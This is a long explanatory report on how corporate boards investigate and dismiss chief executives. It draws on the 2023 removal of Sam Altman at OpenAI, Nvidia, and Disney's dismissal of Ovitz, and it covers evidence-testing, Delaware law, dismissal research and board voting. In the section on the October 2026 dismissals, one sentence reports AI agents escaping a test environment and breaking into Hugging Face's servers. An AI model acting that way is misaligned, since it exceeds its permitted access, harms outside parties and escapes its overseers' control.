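- Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once led, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, wrote publicly in 2024 that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between the two jobs.
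- He accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on a safety review. He did not ask Kwon.
- He described what he called subtle retaliation against Murati after she gave Altman feedback. Diane Yoon had attended meetings between the two, but Sutskever did not speak to her.
- He suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had.

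Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said: "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati.

Sutskever based some of the memo on his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki could have confirmed or denied this. In other passages, Sutskever complained about weak management rather than dishonesty. For example, he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demand, years earlier, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

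Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, drew out most of these admissions by going through the memo and asking Sutskever who had told him each thing and whom he had asked about it. A director could have done the same in an afternoon in November 2023. Sutskever told her that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

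His admissions show that he had not checked the memo, but they don't show that it was wrong. His interests could also have biased him for or against OpenAI. He still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion at the trial, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had reasons not to damage it. But he had also left to found another AI company.

### The "pattern of behavior"

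Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for dismissing Altman, but described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley also described lies and resistance to oversight, as well as concerns that senior executives had brought to the board. Piedmont Exedra reported that she spoke of "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's conduct. Murati was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

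Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put it to Altman that these three and Sutskever had all accused him under oath of lying or misleading people. Altman said he did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He called himself honest and trustworthy, and criticised how the board had handled his removal. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that there had been "misunderstandings", but "I was not trying to deceive the board".

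A misunderstanding could explain almost any one of these episodes. That explanation becomes less likely as the episodes accumulate, but only if they come from separate sources. If one person supplied ten of them and was mistaken about Altman's motives, all ten become weaker evidence. The 2023 memo had this weakness because it depended heavily on Murati. The directors' own complaints about ChatGPT, the startup fund and Toner's seat did not depend on her, so they are better evidence of a pattern than more of her screenshots would have been.

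Murati's evidence was stronger on Altman's management than on his honesty. In September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, she wrote a list of complaints that she apparently shared with him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her description of "constant panic" over projects and people, and her request that Altman bring concerns about her work to her directly. Because she wrote the list before the dispute and apparently showed it to Altman, it is good evidence that her complaints were sincere. But they concerned pressure and shifting priorities, and Murati testified that her criticisms were "completely management related".

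Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony, reported in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Toner said Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision, but that afterwards she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Whichever account is most accurate, the board relied on a witness who did not support its conclusion in public. The directors should have asked her beforehand what she thought they should do and whether she would repeat her account to colleagues.

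### A procedure for testing allegations

The gaps in OpenAI's inquiry suggest what directors should do when someone brings them a case against the chief executive.

1. List each allegation separately, with a date, the words or act complained of, and the reason it matters. Nobody can test "he lies". Directors can test whether he told a particular executive on a particular day that the lawyers had approved a release.
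2. Record how each person knows what they allege. If an executive heard it from a colleague, speak to the colleague.
3. Look for documents from the time, and for a second source who did not learn the story from the first. Ask for whole conversations as well as screenshots, since whoever takes a screenshot chooses where it starts and ends.
4. Retain lawyers who do not work for management. In-house lawyers usually report to the chief executive, and some may be witnesses, as Kwon was.
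5. Preserve messages. Suspend automatic deletion, copy the relevant accounts and avoid self-deleting email, even if a leak seems likely. A court can penalise a company that lets evidence disappear once it expects a lawsuit.
6. Put the allegations to the chief executive and write down his answers.

A director without her own lawyer can be exposed, as Toner learned in the days after the dismissal. She said an OpenAI lawyer told her that the decision might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once, Fortune (2023) reported. A director needs someone without a stake in the outcome to say whether such advice is correct.

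Separate lawyers also help keep an inquiry confidential. In Delaware, a director can normally see the legal advice that the board receives, and both Altman and Brockman were directors. When some directors have conflicts, a board can give a defined task to a special committee of other directors. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery explained that a board can withhold advice from a director if it openly forms such a committee with its own lawyers, or if the director knows that his interests and the board's are opposed. Directors who secretly consult the company's usual lawyers may later have to show what those lawyers wrote to the director they are investigating.

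Hearing the chief executive's side is fair to him and also produces evidence. He may have an email that explains everything, or he may deny something that the documents prove. If he does the latter, the directors have themselves seen him mislead the board and no longer depend on anyone else's account. OpenAI's directors gave up the chance to gather such evidence.

### One allegation in detail

The dispute over Kwon's opinion shows how the procedure works. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal staff group that reviewed new models before release. She then checked with Kwon. Asked whether Altman had told the truth, she answered "no", as Futurism's *Under Oath* also reported. Sutskever's memo included the episode, and his deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

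The allegation contains at least four claims, and the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | Source | Corroboration | Reply | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had decided no review was necessary | Murati, first-hand | Screenshots she gave Sutskever | Altman denies misleading anyone in the company | Altman's exact words, and whether the screenshots show the whole exchange |
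| The lawyers had not decided this | Murati, after checking with Kwon | Sutskever did not ask Kwon | The same general denial | Kwon's own account and any written advice |
| Altman knew that his statement was false | An inference from the first two claims | Similar episodes, if other people witnessed them | He speaks of "misunderstandings" with the board | He may have misheard or misremembered the advice |
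| OpenAI released the model without the review | Musk's lawyer, at the trial | Sutskever did not know whether the review took place | OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever's knowledge | The safety board's records should settle it |

Interviewing Kwon and requesting the safety board's records would have removed much of the doubt about the second and fourth claims. The third claim is the hardest to prove and the most important, because an honest mistake about legal advice is no reason to stop trusting someone.

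Even if all four claims are true, they show only that Altman deceived an executive, whereas the board's public complaint was that he had not been candid with the directors. To connect the two, the directors would have to show that he gave them the same false information, or argue that they could not trust a chief executive who misled his staff about safety. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk who was paid $1,500 an hour, made a version of the second argument. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming the facts as Musk's lawyer presented them and did not vouch for them.

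### Why the directors worked in secret

OpenAI's directors had reasons to keep quiet and move fast. Toner said in her 2024 interview that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board as soon as he suspected what it was planning. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so if everyone voted, the other four all had to agree to remove Altman, and losing one of them would tie the vote. Toner believed that Altman was already trying to remove her. Sutskever, who was also one of the four, changed sides within three days of the announcement.

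Altman was also close to the people whose evidence the board needed. Employees who expect the chief executive to keep his job have good reason to say nothing, especially if he decides their pay and promotion. McCauley testified that after the dismissal, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, the fear of a counter-campaign was justified.

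The directors seem to have underestimated the problems their secrecy would cause. Four of them signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November 2023, before he had answered any of the allegations, and WilmerHale later found that they had acted without a full inquiry. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Almost all of them threatened to leave, and in their letter to the board they attacked the process it had used to dismiss Altman. Murati, the board's main source and its choice as interim chief executive, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

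A board can work in secret without rushing. Murati already knew about the concerns, so OpenAI's directors could have checked much of the memo by having an outside lawyer interview three more people, perhaps Kwon, Pachocki and Yoon. They could then have put the main allegations to Altman a day or two before the vote, once he was on leave and the lawyers had copies of his messages. Each interview would have raised the risk of a leak, but that still looks like a smaller risk than facing angry staff with an unchecked memo.

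A board can also announce its investigation at the start. Investigators can then approach witnesses openly and ask staff to keep their messages, but the publicity puts immediate pressure on the chief executive and the company. Openness is easier for a board responding to outside reports. A board that suspects its chief executive of lying to it has more reason to gather some evidence before telling them.

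### How staff can reach the board

Sutskever could bring his concerns to the other directors because he was one of them. Most employees have no such access, so a board that wants to hear from them has to set up a channel in advance.

Federal law requires the audit committee of a listed American company to let employees submit concerns about accounting and auditing confidentially and anonymously, usually through a hotline. The requirement applies to Nvidia and, since its listing, to Anthropic, but not to OpenAI while it remains private. It does not cover concerns about the safety of AI models.

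A California law on frontier AI, SB 53, partly fills that gap. Since January 2026, large developers have had to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, such as the chief executive, of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The law also forbids retaliation. But it covers only some employees and subjects. A researcher who learned that the chief executive had hidden a financial interest from the board would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report suspected illegal conduct.

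Board committees are another route to directors, provided the chief executive does not sit on them. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, Altman was a member. He had left the committee by that September, and the company declined to comment on his departure, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, but its members are staff, so it cannot replace direct access to directors.

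It also helps if directors can understand a technical complaint without asking management to explain it. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Taylor, who chairs the board, said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen the committee's work.

Employees have doubted such channels for years. In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat published in full. They asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already said publicly that he was fired partly because of a memo about weak security he shared with directors. thezvi's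 *OpenAI #8* recounts his claim that the company told him the memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped the company investigate an incident it disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

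The three describe different explanations for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she told them she no longer needed it and asked them to do so. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports both accounts. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

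OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

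On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. In the letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that their abrupt dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

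The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot disclose without exposing confidential information or the researchers' private affairs. Or managers may have used broad confidentiality rules against people whose work had become inconvenient. The dispute is mainly about contact with an outside evaluator and the handling of information, so it is only indirect evidence of whether employees would take a complaint to directors.

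It could still discourage them. An employee who does not know what the three researchers did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious choice is to avoid them all. That would leave the Safety and Security Committee more dependent on management for information. The committee could reduce the damage by reading the investigation file, hearing from the three researchers directly, and telling staff which rules the researchers broke, if any, and which ways of raising a concern remain protected.

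## Deciding whether the conduct justifies dismissal

After testing the evidence, directors have to decide whether they are allowed to dismiss the chief executive, whether they are required to, and whether they should. A board usually has the power to dismiss but no obligation to use it, and a dismissal that a court would uphold can still be a mistake.

### May, must and should

Most companies' governing documents let the board dismiss an officer for any reason or none, but directors rarely have to dismiss anyone. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), about the entertainment company's dismissal of its president, Michael Ovitz. The trial judge had read Disney's documents as giving the board "the right, but not the duty" to remove officers, and the Supreme Court upheld his ruling. Directors must still respond to serious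 misconduct. One of the court's examples of bad faith is a director who knows he has a duty to act and intentionally does nothing. If directors learn that the chief executive is breaking export-control law, for instance, they have to stop it, though they may be able to do so without a dismissal. They would have to remove a chief executive whom a court had barred from serving as an officer of a public company, if theirs was one.

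WilmerHale found that Sam Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means that OpenAI's board did not have to dismiss him. The finding does not settle whether dismissing him was a good decision.

No legal test determines whether a board should dismiss a chief executive. If directors have lost trust in him, a practical question is whether they could still do their job with him in place. They might consider how much of what he tells them they would now have to check, whether they could check it, whether he misled them again after they objected, and who would replace him. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, its board said a series of meetings had satisfied it of his candour and ability to lead. It added that, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Candour, ability and outside risk are sensible criteria for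 a dismissal too, but meetings with the person under investigation are weak evidence of candour unless directors can compare his answers with documents or other witnesses' accounts.

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors decided properly if they were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. Judges do not normally ask whether they would have made the same decision as the board.

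A shareholder who challenges a decision must overcome that presumption by showing that the directors breached their duty of care or loyalty, or acted in bad faith. A breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence, such as ignoring important facts that were reasonably available. If the shareholder proves a breach, the directors must show that the decision was entirely fair to the company and its shareholders. Otherwise, the court upholds the decision unless it had no rational business purpose.

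The Delaware Supreme Court also held that gross negligence alone is not bad faith. Directors act in bad faith if they intend to harm the company or consciously disregard their responsibilities. A director who votes to dismiss a chief executive to settle a grudge is therefore in a worse legal position than one who votes without reading enough of the papers.

Suppose a board concludes that its chief executive has misled it several times, but nobody has found a crime or a financial loss. To justify dismissing him, the directors would need to have examined the available facts, to believe honestly that the company would be better off without him, and to have no personal stake in the outcome. They would not have to prove in court that he lied. They could easily show a rational purpose, because part-time directors rely on the chief executive for information and cannot oversee the company if they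 do not believe him.

OpenAI's directors would probably have met this standard in 2023, since Delaware courts generally apply the rule to nonprofit boards too. Their reliance on Ilya Sutskever's unchecked memo could have been criticized, but the three non-employee directors also had complaints of their own, and the Disney directors won even though they never met to vote on Ovitz's dismissal. Helen Toner could also have been accused of having a personal interest, because she believed Altman was trying to remove her from the board. Courts are reluctant to treat a director's wish to keep a seat as disqualifying by itself, though it would have been a reason for her colleagues to assess the evidence themselves.

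The rule gives equal protection to a board that keeps its chief executive. It is a standard for judging whether directors are liable, and it is much easier to meet than the one OpenAI's employees applied when they threatened to leave.

### What counts as cause

Dismissal for cause means dismissal on grounds that a contract or bylaw defines as misconduct or failure. Executives' contracts commonly list a conviction for a serious crime, fraud, wilful misconduct, gross negligence, a serious breach of the contract or company policy, and refusal to do the job. Many also require the board to give written notice and let the executive fix the problem if possible. Poor results usually do not count as cause, and neither does a loss of trust unless the board can connect it to one of the listed grounds.

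Whether a dismissal is for cause mainly affects what the executive receives. An executive dismissed without cause typically gets severance pay, often a multiple of salary and bonus, and may keep some shares or options not yet earned. If the company proves cause, the executive usually loses both, and some plans also cancel options already earned. But a board that alleges cause may have to prove specific misconduct to a judge or arbitrator. Directors who have lost trust in an executive but cannot prove fraud will usually do better to dismiss without cause and pay what the contract requires.

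A board that dismisses a chief executive without cause should still keep a way to recover the severance. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, without cause in 2019 over a relationship with an employee that broke company policy. The company later sued him, alleging that he had hidden other such relationships from its investigators. Easterbrook replied that McDonald's already had the relevant information when it negotiated his exit, but in 2021 he settled and returned cash and shares worth about $105 million. A separation agreement can let the company reclaim severance if it later finds evidence that would have justified dismissal for cause.

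Equity and severance terms give a board less leverage over founders than over hired executives, who can lose a lot of money under them if dismissed. Sam Altman had no equity in OpenAI in 2023. Jensen Huang already owns most of what he might otherwise lose if Nvidia dismissed him, and Nvidia has told shareholders for years that its executives have no severance agreements.

### Disney and Michael Ovitz

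Ovitz was one of Hollywood's most powerful agents when Disney hired him as president in 1995. He was giving up a business that earned him $20 million or more a year, so he asked for protection in case the new job ended early. Disney gave him a five-year contract under which it could avoid a large payment only if he had committed gross negligence or malfeasance. Otherwise he would receive:

- his remaining salary
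- $7.5 million for each remaining year, in place of bonuses
- three million share options, available immediately
- $10 million in place of a further set of options.

By autumn 1996 Ovitz was getting on poorly with Disney's other executives. Michael Eisner, the chief executive and an old friend of his, wrote to two directors that he did not trust Ovitz. Eisner badly wanted to avoid the severance payment, and repeatedly asked Sanford Litvack, Disney's general counsel, whether the company had cause to dismiss Ovitz. Litvack thought it obviously did not. He also refused to threaten dismissal for cause to negotiate a smaller payment, because Disney would have had to admit, if pressed, that it had no case. Ovitz left in December after 14 months, with about $38 million in cash and the options. The Delaware Supreme Court put the total at roughly $130 million, while the law firm Perkins Coie (2005)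 put it at about $140 million.

Shareholders sued on Disney's behalf, arguing that Ovitz was insubordinate, lied habitually and broke company rules on expenses and gifts, and that the directors had therefore given him money he was not owed. After a 37-day trial, the Court of Chancery rejected each accusation. It found no evidence that Ovitz had told a material falsehood at Disney, and concluded that he had disagreed with Eisner's approach but had not defied his instructions. Perkins Coie noted that the judge sharply criticised the directors but cleared them.

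The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2006. It also rejected the claim that the payment was waste, meaning an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could think the company had received fair value. Disney owed the money under a contract, so the payment could be waste only if the contract had been wasteful when Disney signed it. In practice, the contract a board agrees to when it hires an executive sets the cost of dismissing them later.

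Eisner's loss of trust in Ovitz did not reduce the payment Ovitz received. Courts would probably treat a chief executive's contract the same way. The case is less helpful on who must decide to dismiss a chief executive, because Ovitz was president. The court accepted that Eisner could dismiss him without a board vote, but only the board could have dismissed Eisner.

### Measures short of dismissal

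In the Disney case, the court described Eisner as having three options: keep Ovitz as president, move him to another job or dismiss him. A board dealing with a chief executive has more options than these.

| Measure | Enough when | Not enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | The lapse was minor or a first offence, and the chief executive admits it | He has ignored an earlier warning or denies what the documents show |
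| Reporting duties, such as telling the board before every major release | He left directors uninformed but did not give them false information | He controls every source the board could use to check his reports |
| Loss of the board seat | He used the seat to put pressure on other directors or to influence decisions about himself | The problem is how he runs the company |
| A separate chair | He has too much control over agendas and board papers, but directors still believe him | The chair depends on him or will not challenge him |
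| Leave during an inquiry | The allegation is serious, the evidence is incomplete, and he could influence witnesses | The evidence is already clear, so that leave only delays the decision |

Warnings have to be direct. Eisner first sent Litvack to tell Ovitz to look for another job. Ovitz answered that if Eisner wanted him to leave, Eisner could tell him to his face. Months later, Eisner asked a director who was going on holiday with Ovitz to speak to him, and Ovitz only then began to understand how serious his position was. A board leaves less room for hope or misunderstanding if it sends a letter setting out what happened, what must change and by when.

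A warning can also produce better evidence. If OpenAI's directors had required Altman in writing to report every product launch and outside financial interest, another omission would have been a clear breach of an instruction. But a chief executive who receives a warning also learns that his job is at risk. If Toner was right that Altman would use any notice to undermine the board, a warning would have worked only if the board had also put him on leave or otherwise limited his power to retaliate.

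Changing the chief executive's position needs more preparation. Most boards would have to ask him to resign his seat or decline to renominate him at the next election to remove him from the board. Many contracts let an executive resign for "good reason" and collect severance if the company reduces his role. Disney could not give Ovitz a lesser job without triggering the same payment or a costly lawsuit over it. Before taking away a title, directors should check whether doing so would cost as much as a dismissal.

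OpenAI and Nvidia both used some of these measures when they reinstated a chief executive. OpenAI kept Altman off the board for a time, and Nvidia kept Harvey Jones as chair. A separate chair may be enough at Nvidia if the main problem was weak oversight, but not if the investigation found that Huang had knowingly broken export-control rules, because a chair who meets him a few times a month could not supervise every sale.

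### Whether a safety mission should lower the threshold

The best argument for dismissing the head of an AI developer more readily is that directors can make two kinds of mistake, and one may be far worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the chief executive is untrustworthy, *L* the harm from keeping an untrustworthy one, and *C* the harm from dismissing a trustworthy one. Dismissal is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when:

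*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If dismissing a trustworthy chief executive would be as harmful as keeping an untrustworthy one, directors should be more than 50% sure that the chief executive is untrustworthy before they act. If keeping an untrustworthy one would be nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%. A chief executive who hides a dangerous flaw in a frontier model could harm many people outside the company, perhaps irreversibly, and a board that waits for proof of harm will act too late to prevent it.

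The best argument on the other side is that directors can easily underestimate *C*, which includes harm to the mission as well as lost money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over their work. The successor may also be less careful, and executives who fear dismissal on a suspicion may tell directors less. *L* is largely a guess, so directors who imagine a large enough catastrophe can justify dismissing anyone on almost no evidence. That would give an ambitious colleague or a rival an easy way to remove a chief executive.

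Because of the company's mission, a board should require less harm before it acts, but it should check the facts just as carefully. If Altman misrepresented legal advice about a safety review, as Mira Murati testified, directors could treat that as grounds for dismissal before the model had hurt anyone, but they needed to check her account first. When the possible harm is severe and the facts are still uncertain, placing the chief executive on leave is better than immediate dismissal because it removes their control while the board investigates.

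The argument for a lower threshold is weaker at Nvidia, which does not decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. A closer equivalent at Nvidia is selling chips to a prohibited buyer, which is also hard to undo. Export-control law already gives directors a standard for judging such conduct, so they need to rely less on a broad idea of mission.

### How often boards force chief executives out

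Researchers struggle to count dismissals because companies often describe them as resignations. For *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) had coders read news reports and regulatory filings on 4,141 departures from large and medium-sized American companies. The coders classed 870 as dismissals for poor job performance and 153 as dismissals for personal issues, which include behaviour and breaches of company policy. Together, these dismissals were about a quarter of all departures. The classifications differed from those in three earlier collections in 10% to 25% of cases. The open database now covers 1992 to 2023, according to *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021).

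The finance professor Lucian Taylor told The Fiscal Times that boards of Fortune 500 companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives a year (*The Cost of Entrenchment*, 2011). His paper *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) models a board that learns about a chief executive's ability from the company's results and weighs the benefit of a better replacement against the cost of a change. To match the real dismissal rate, Taylor had to assume that the average board acts as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that to entrenchment, meaning that directors protect the person in charge, and estimated that eliminating entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%. He cautioned that some entrenchment may be worth having, because a friendly board can help a company attract a talented leader.

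Boards may remove more chief executives than the official dismissals suggest. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, measured how often chief executives left companies with excellent share returns and attributed any higher rate at weaker companies to poor performance. Their main sample had 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011. A standard method that sorts departures into forced and voluntary classed 2.8% of chief executives a year as forced out, but they estimated that poor performance caused 38% to 55% of all departures, or roughly 4% to 6% of chief executives a year. They also found that supposedly voluntary departures were about twice as common at the worst performers as at the best.

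If many resignations are really dismissals, Taylor's $200 million figure is probably too high, because he chose it to fit a dismissal rate that doesn't count them. Jenter and Lewellen also challenged the assumption, in models like his, that a chief executive's ability stays constant. They found that boards gave results from three years earlier only about a third of the weight they gave to the previous year's, which suggests boards thought a leader's ability, or fit with the company, could change quickly.

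Founders were less likely than other chief executives to be openly forced out, but no less likely to leave after bad results, so counting only openly forced departures makes them seem safer than they are. Neither method classifies Huang's resignation well. Coders would have to rely on press reports, and Jenter and Lewellen's comparison would most likely treat the resignation as unrelated to performance because it came in a quarter of record revenue.

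Boards with more outside directors respond more strongly to poor results. Michael Weisbach found in *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988) that share returns and earnings predicted a chief executive's resignation better at companies with mostly outside directors than at those where insiders dominated. But a strong response can be unfair. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures from 1993 to 2009 and found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives when the whole industry did badly, which the chief executives could hardly have caused. An AI company's directors could make the opposite mistake and credit a chief executive with results that almost anyone would have achieved during a boom.

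The executive search firm Spencer Stuart counted 168 new chief executives at S&P 1500 companies in 2025, the most since 2010 (*2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions*, 2026). That is about 11% of the companies in the index, close to the average annual turnover in Jenter and Lewellen's sample. The figures do not show how many of these changes boards forced.

### What happens after a founder leaves

Evidence from start-ups is closer to OpenAI's situation. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) followed 11,929 venture-backed American companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% replaced at least one founder. Those companies did worse on average, but investors may replace founders because a company is already in trouble, so this is weak evidence that replacing a founder harms performance.

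Ewens and Marx separated the two by using changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. When a state enforced these agreements less strictly, start-ups could hire experienced outsiders more easily, and they replaced more founders. The legal changes were unrelated to whether a particular company was failing. Using only the replacements that these changes explained, they found that replacing a founder made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit was larger when the founder held a top executive post, and also when the founder left the company altogether. This method measures the effect at companies that replaced a founder because good successors were easier to hire. It provides much less evidence about boards that dismiss a founder when nobody suitable is available to take over.

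*Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) also reported large gains when well-known investors led the change of chief executive. The successors were disproportionately outsiders who had run a start-up. But Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found that among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, though the survivors grew considerably faster. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, found that losing senior managers hurt the performance of young British companies, apparently because the managers were hard to replace.

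The availability of a good successor may explain much of the difference. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia had a lasting successor ready, unlike the start-ups in which Ewens and Marx found a benefit. Investors also usually drive a founder's replacement at a start-up, but OpenAI's investors had no part in Altman's dismissal.

Research on personal misconduct gives boards a reason to act even when results are good. In *The consequences of managerial indiscretions* (2018), Cline, Walkling and Yore studied accusations against executives over matters such as affairs, violence and dishonesty. The accused executives' companies lost market value and business partners, had lower operating margins, and were more likely to face unrelated shareholder lawsuits and federal investigations. The lawsuits and investigations fit the idea that dishonesty in one setting can be a sign of dishonesty in another, but the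 same companies tended to have weak governance, which could have caused both the misconduct and the later trouble. A board would still need evidence about its own chief executive.

The larger samples in these studies cover listed companies like Nvidia, although a $200 million replacement cost would be trivial for a company worth trillions of dollars. Most of the studies measure success by share prices, profits or a profitable sale, none of which shows how well OpenAI's nonprofit board served its mission. If a new chief executive delayed a profitable but unsafe model, the lost revenue would count as a failure by these measures, and the harm prevented would not be counted.

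## Calling the meeting and taking the vote

To dismiss a chief executive, directors must vote at a valid meeting or sign a valid written consent. No director can dismiss the chief executive alone, and a private agreement has no legal effect, even among all the directors. Without a valid vote or consent, the chief executive may still legally hold the job.

### Meetings, notice and quorum

A board holds regular meetings on dates fixed in advance, and special meetings when someone with the authority to call one does so. The difference matters mainly for notice. According to the law firm DLA Piper, Delaware's corporation law sets no notice period for board meetings, so directors have to check the bylaws. Bylaws commonly require a day or two's notice of a special meeting and none of a regular one, because directors already know the date.

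OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let the president or any two directors call a special meeting. Whoever called it had to give every director 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or electronically, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to state the date, place and time, but it did not have to state the purpose. A director who attended without proper notice lost the right to object to the lack of notice, unless they came to object and did so at the start.

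A quorum is the minimum number of directors who must take part. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* sets it at a majority of the total number of directors unless the company's documents change it, and the bylaws can lower it to one-third. Vacant seats count toward the total. An opinion on the Delaware Courts website concerns Farley, the only remaining director on the three-seat board of Applied Energetics, who issued himself 25 million shares and set his own salary at $150,000 a year. The Court of Chancery held that he could not do this at a meeting, because one director out of three is not a quorum, or by signing a written consent alone. A board that has lost several members should therefore check its quorum before it acts. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made a quorum easier to reach by counting only the directors in office.

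Directors can attend by telephone or video if they can all hear one another, so a video call can be a board meeting.

### Majority, recusal and written consent

Once there is a quorum, a majority of the directors present decides, unless the company's documents require more. The majority is based on directors present, not votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If six directors attend and one abstains, a motion still needs four votes, but if that director leaves the meeting, it needs only three votes from the remaining five.

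Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a personal interest in it. A chief executive who sits on the board has an interest in keeping the job, but Delaware has no general rule barring him from voting on his own dismissal. The state's conflict statute mainly covers transactions between a company and its directors or officers, as did the conflict provisions in OpenAI's 2016 bylaws. The other directors can ask him to leave while they talk, but they would be wise to assume he will vote against dismissal and to make sure they have enough votes without his.

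A board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director signs a written consent. Directors therefore cannot use this method to dismiss a chief executive who sits on the board and refuses to sign. At Nvidia, for example, the other directors would need a meeting to dismiss Jensen Huang, the chief executive, without his agreement, because he is also a director.

Delaware Code's *§ 228. Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2024) lets shareholders and the members of a nonprofit act in writing with only as many signatures as the votes they would need at a full meeting. OpenAI's bylaws made its directors the nonprofit's members as well, so they had this option, which most boards do not have.

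### OpenAI's vote in November 2023

Three of OpenAI's six directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, also worked for the company. The table shows what the other three could have done on their own under the 2016 bylaws. OpenAI had probably amended those bylaws by 2023, because they allowed at most seven directors and the board had nine early that year.

| Method | Requirement | Could the three do it alone? |
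|---|---|---|
| Meeting with all six directors | Four votes | No. Three votes would only tie |
| Meeting with four or five directors | Three votes | Yes, but only if at least one employee director attended |
| Meeting with only the three | Four directors for a quorum | No |
| Written consent of the board | Six signatures | No |
| Written consent of the members, to remove directors | Four signatures | No |

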